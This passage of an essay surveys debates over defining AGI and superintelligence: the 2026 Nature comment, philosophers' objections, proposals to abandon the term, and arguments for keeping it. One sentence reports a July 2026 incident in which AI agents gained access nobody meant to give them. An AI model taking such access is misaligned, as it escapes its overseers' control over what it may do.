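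Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long history of premature claims. Google DeepMind answered that generality isn't enough without performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that fixing every flaw would require a superintelligence. That is true, but there are standards between those models' performance and perfection. A paralegal who gets 99 citations out of 100 right isn't superhuman, and it is reasonable to ask for the same accuracy from an AI system before calling it generally intelligent.

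Their text is also more cautious than their title. They say general intelligence should be thought of as a scorecard with many dimensions, not as a yes-or-no question. A reader who accepts this might publish the scorecard without claiming that AGI has arrived.

By February 2026 models had improved a lot, and Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a stronger version of the argument in a comment in *Nature*. They require depth as well as breadth, so a superficial grasp of many subjects wouldn't be enough. According to Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the comment, they reject four common requirements for general intelligence: being perfect, mastering every subject, thinking like a person and outperforming all people. They argue that no individual person meets the first two and that there may be many kinds of mind.

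The four then consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. At the first, a system can hold an ordinary conversation. At the second, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because hardly any people reach it. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

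This is a good argument against anyone who sets a higher standard for machines than for people. Philosophers raised several objections, some hard to answer, in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

One disagreement concerns reliability. Chen and his co-authors say that people also have false memories and biases, often state them confidently, and are still intelligent. A commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of her subject she knows badly, and would probably make most of her mistakes there, while a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable". That is too strong, but the difference matters a great deal to users. A doctor who says "I'm not sure, ask a cardiologist" is much safer than one who makes just as many mistakes but always sounds equally confident.

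Another objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who reached it in a year. That answer works for judging a finished skill, but less well for judging general intelligence, which most people think includes coping with new things. For example, if a company changed its rules every year, an employee who needed ten years to learn them would never catch up.

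Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the whole internet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened this objection a little, but before playing its first game, Astra had been trained on far more text than any person has read.

The *Nature* comment also accepts that language models don't form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this far too brief. He wrote that general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to form new goals in response to new situations, and that the comparison simply assumes it doesn't.

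The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. A table that listed a good answer to every question anyone could type would pass any written test, but looking up answers isn't thinking. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but its size doesn't matter to Maudlin because his point is about what "intelligence" means. He thinks people reasonably credit each other with intelligence partly because they know that other people have similar brains. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intelligence is only behaviour, but not for an employer who only wants correct answers.

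*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out that the *Nature* comment starts by discussing general intelligence and then calls it AGI. This may be the most important problem. The two terms sound the same in everyday language, but the Charter's AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people at most paid work. Even if the comment is entirely right that language models are generally intelligent, an accountant who read "AGI is here" would be wrong to conclude that a machine could do her job.

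### Proposals to drop or demote the term

Goldfeder and colleagues think "general" is the wrong word because people aren't general either. Evolution made them good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and they hardly notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a fairly simple program can beat him, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

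When LeCun made this argument in 2025, Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means doing well at every possible problem. They argued that a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

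Both sides have a point, but they judge generality on different scales. People are extremely specialised when measured against every possible problem, yet an adult who can cook, argue, drive and learn Portuguese is very general compared with a chess program or a bat. Most definitions of AGI require only the second comparison.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is a good reason not to require a machine to excel at everything computable. But they go too far in calling Google DeepMind's definition infeasible, since it requires only the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that skilled people already do.

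Their replacement is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. The emphasis on learning is close to Chollet's, but the definition shares some problems with earlier ones. The abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important", while the formal definition says "any task", which could include juggling and whistling. They also leave "utility" for others to define and don't say how quickly a system must learn to qualify. People already disagree about what counts as "economically valuable work", so they are unlikely to agree on which tasks are useful.

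Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't propose a better definition. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field, because it makes six existing problems worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money and luck decide which goals the field adopts.
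- "General" becomes an excuse for not deciding what a system is for.
- Many of the people whom AI will affect have no say in its goals.

Other researchers can test and refute a team's claim that its model makes fewer errors when reading chest X-rays, but it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the claim that the model is "a step towards AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend setting many specific goals, pursuing them in more than one way, and involving more people in choosing them.

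If the field does need one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Few people would object to that, but it is even vaguer than AGI, and nearly every AI company already claims to be doing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that companies can pursue AGI if they like, but reaching it wouldn't be a milestone. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and changed the world almost at once. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI exists, and they expect any economic effects to take decades because companies have to reorganise and train their staff first.

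They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A model that could run a bank has little power if it can only send suggestions to a manager. They think people can keep deciding what AI is allowed to do however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to insist on oversight.

The launch of Astra supports the first part of their argument, since Brockman's talk of an AGI era changed nothing formally. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence against the second part, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. People may therefore discover that a system has more power than they decided to give it.

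### Reasons to keep an imprecise term

Morris and colleagues defend the concept of AGI because it is tied to goals, predictions and risks that people already discuss. OpenAI would still be trying to build very capable general systems if everyone stopped using the term. A voter who thinks nobody should build a machine that can do everything people can do needs a way to say so before researchers agree on a test.

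Many useful words have no exact boundary. No particular number of trees makes a forest, yet people can protect forests and notice when one is gone. Chen and his co-authors similarly say that people "recognize paradigm cases" of intelligence "without needing exact boundaries".

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues provide another argument for keeping the term, probably without intending to. They cite privacy researchers who argue that disagreement about what "privacy" means is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Supporters of "AGI" could say the same about their term. In 1997 Gubrud wanted a word for machines that could replace soldiers and miners, and today the term also helps people discuss systems that write software.

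The reply is that privacy doesn't determine where most of a research field's computing power goes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that a better definition would help, because "intelligence" and "general" sound like promises to solve almost any problem. They may be right about the hype, but they admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids it, and they credit Morris and colleagues with already avoiding the false impression of agreement.

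The precision the term "AGI" needs depends on its use. A newspaper column about the future of work can use it loosely, as long as readers get a rough idea of what it means. A contract, a licensing law or an announcement that AGI has arrived needs a test that other people can apply.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Some companies have moved on from "AGI" to a more ambitious term, "superintelligence." In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier proposed the million-dollar test.

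The term "superintelligence" has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether to compare a system with average adults or with skilled professionals, because it has to be better than everyone. Most of the other questions remain. Credo AI's *Artificial General Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes a system whose general capabilities vastly exceed those of any person "across any task".

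A system that is far better than everyone at everything except comforting a frightened child could be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions, but not by IBM's. Hassabis might also reject it, because he expects a superintelligence to do things that no human brain can do. The definitions don't quantify "greatly" or "vastly", or specify whose interest "domains of interest" refers to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that people disagree about superintelligence for the same reasons they disagree about AGI.

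Superintelligence could also be harder to test for. Beating the best human players shows that a chess program is better at chess than any person. But people would have to judge a system's legal arguments or novels, and a superintelligent system would, by definition, write them better than any of its judges could.
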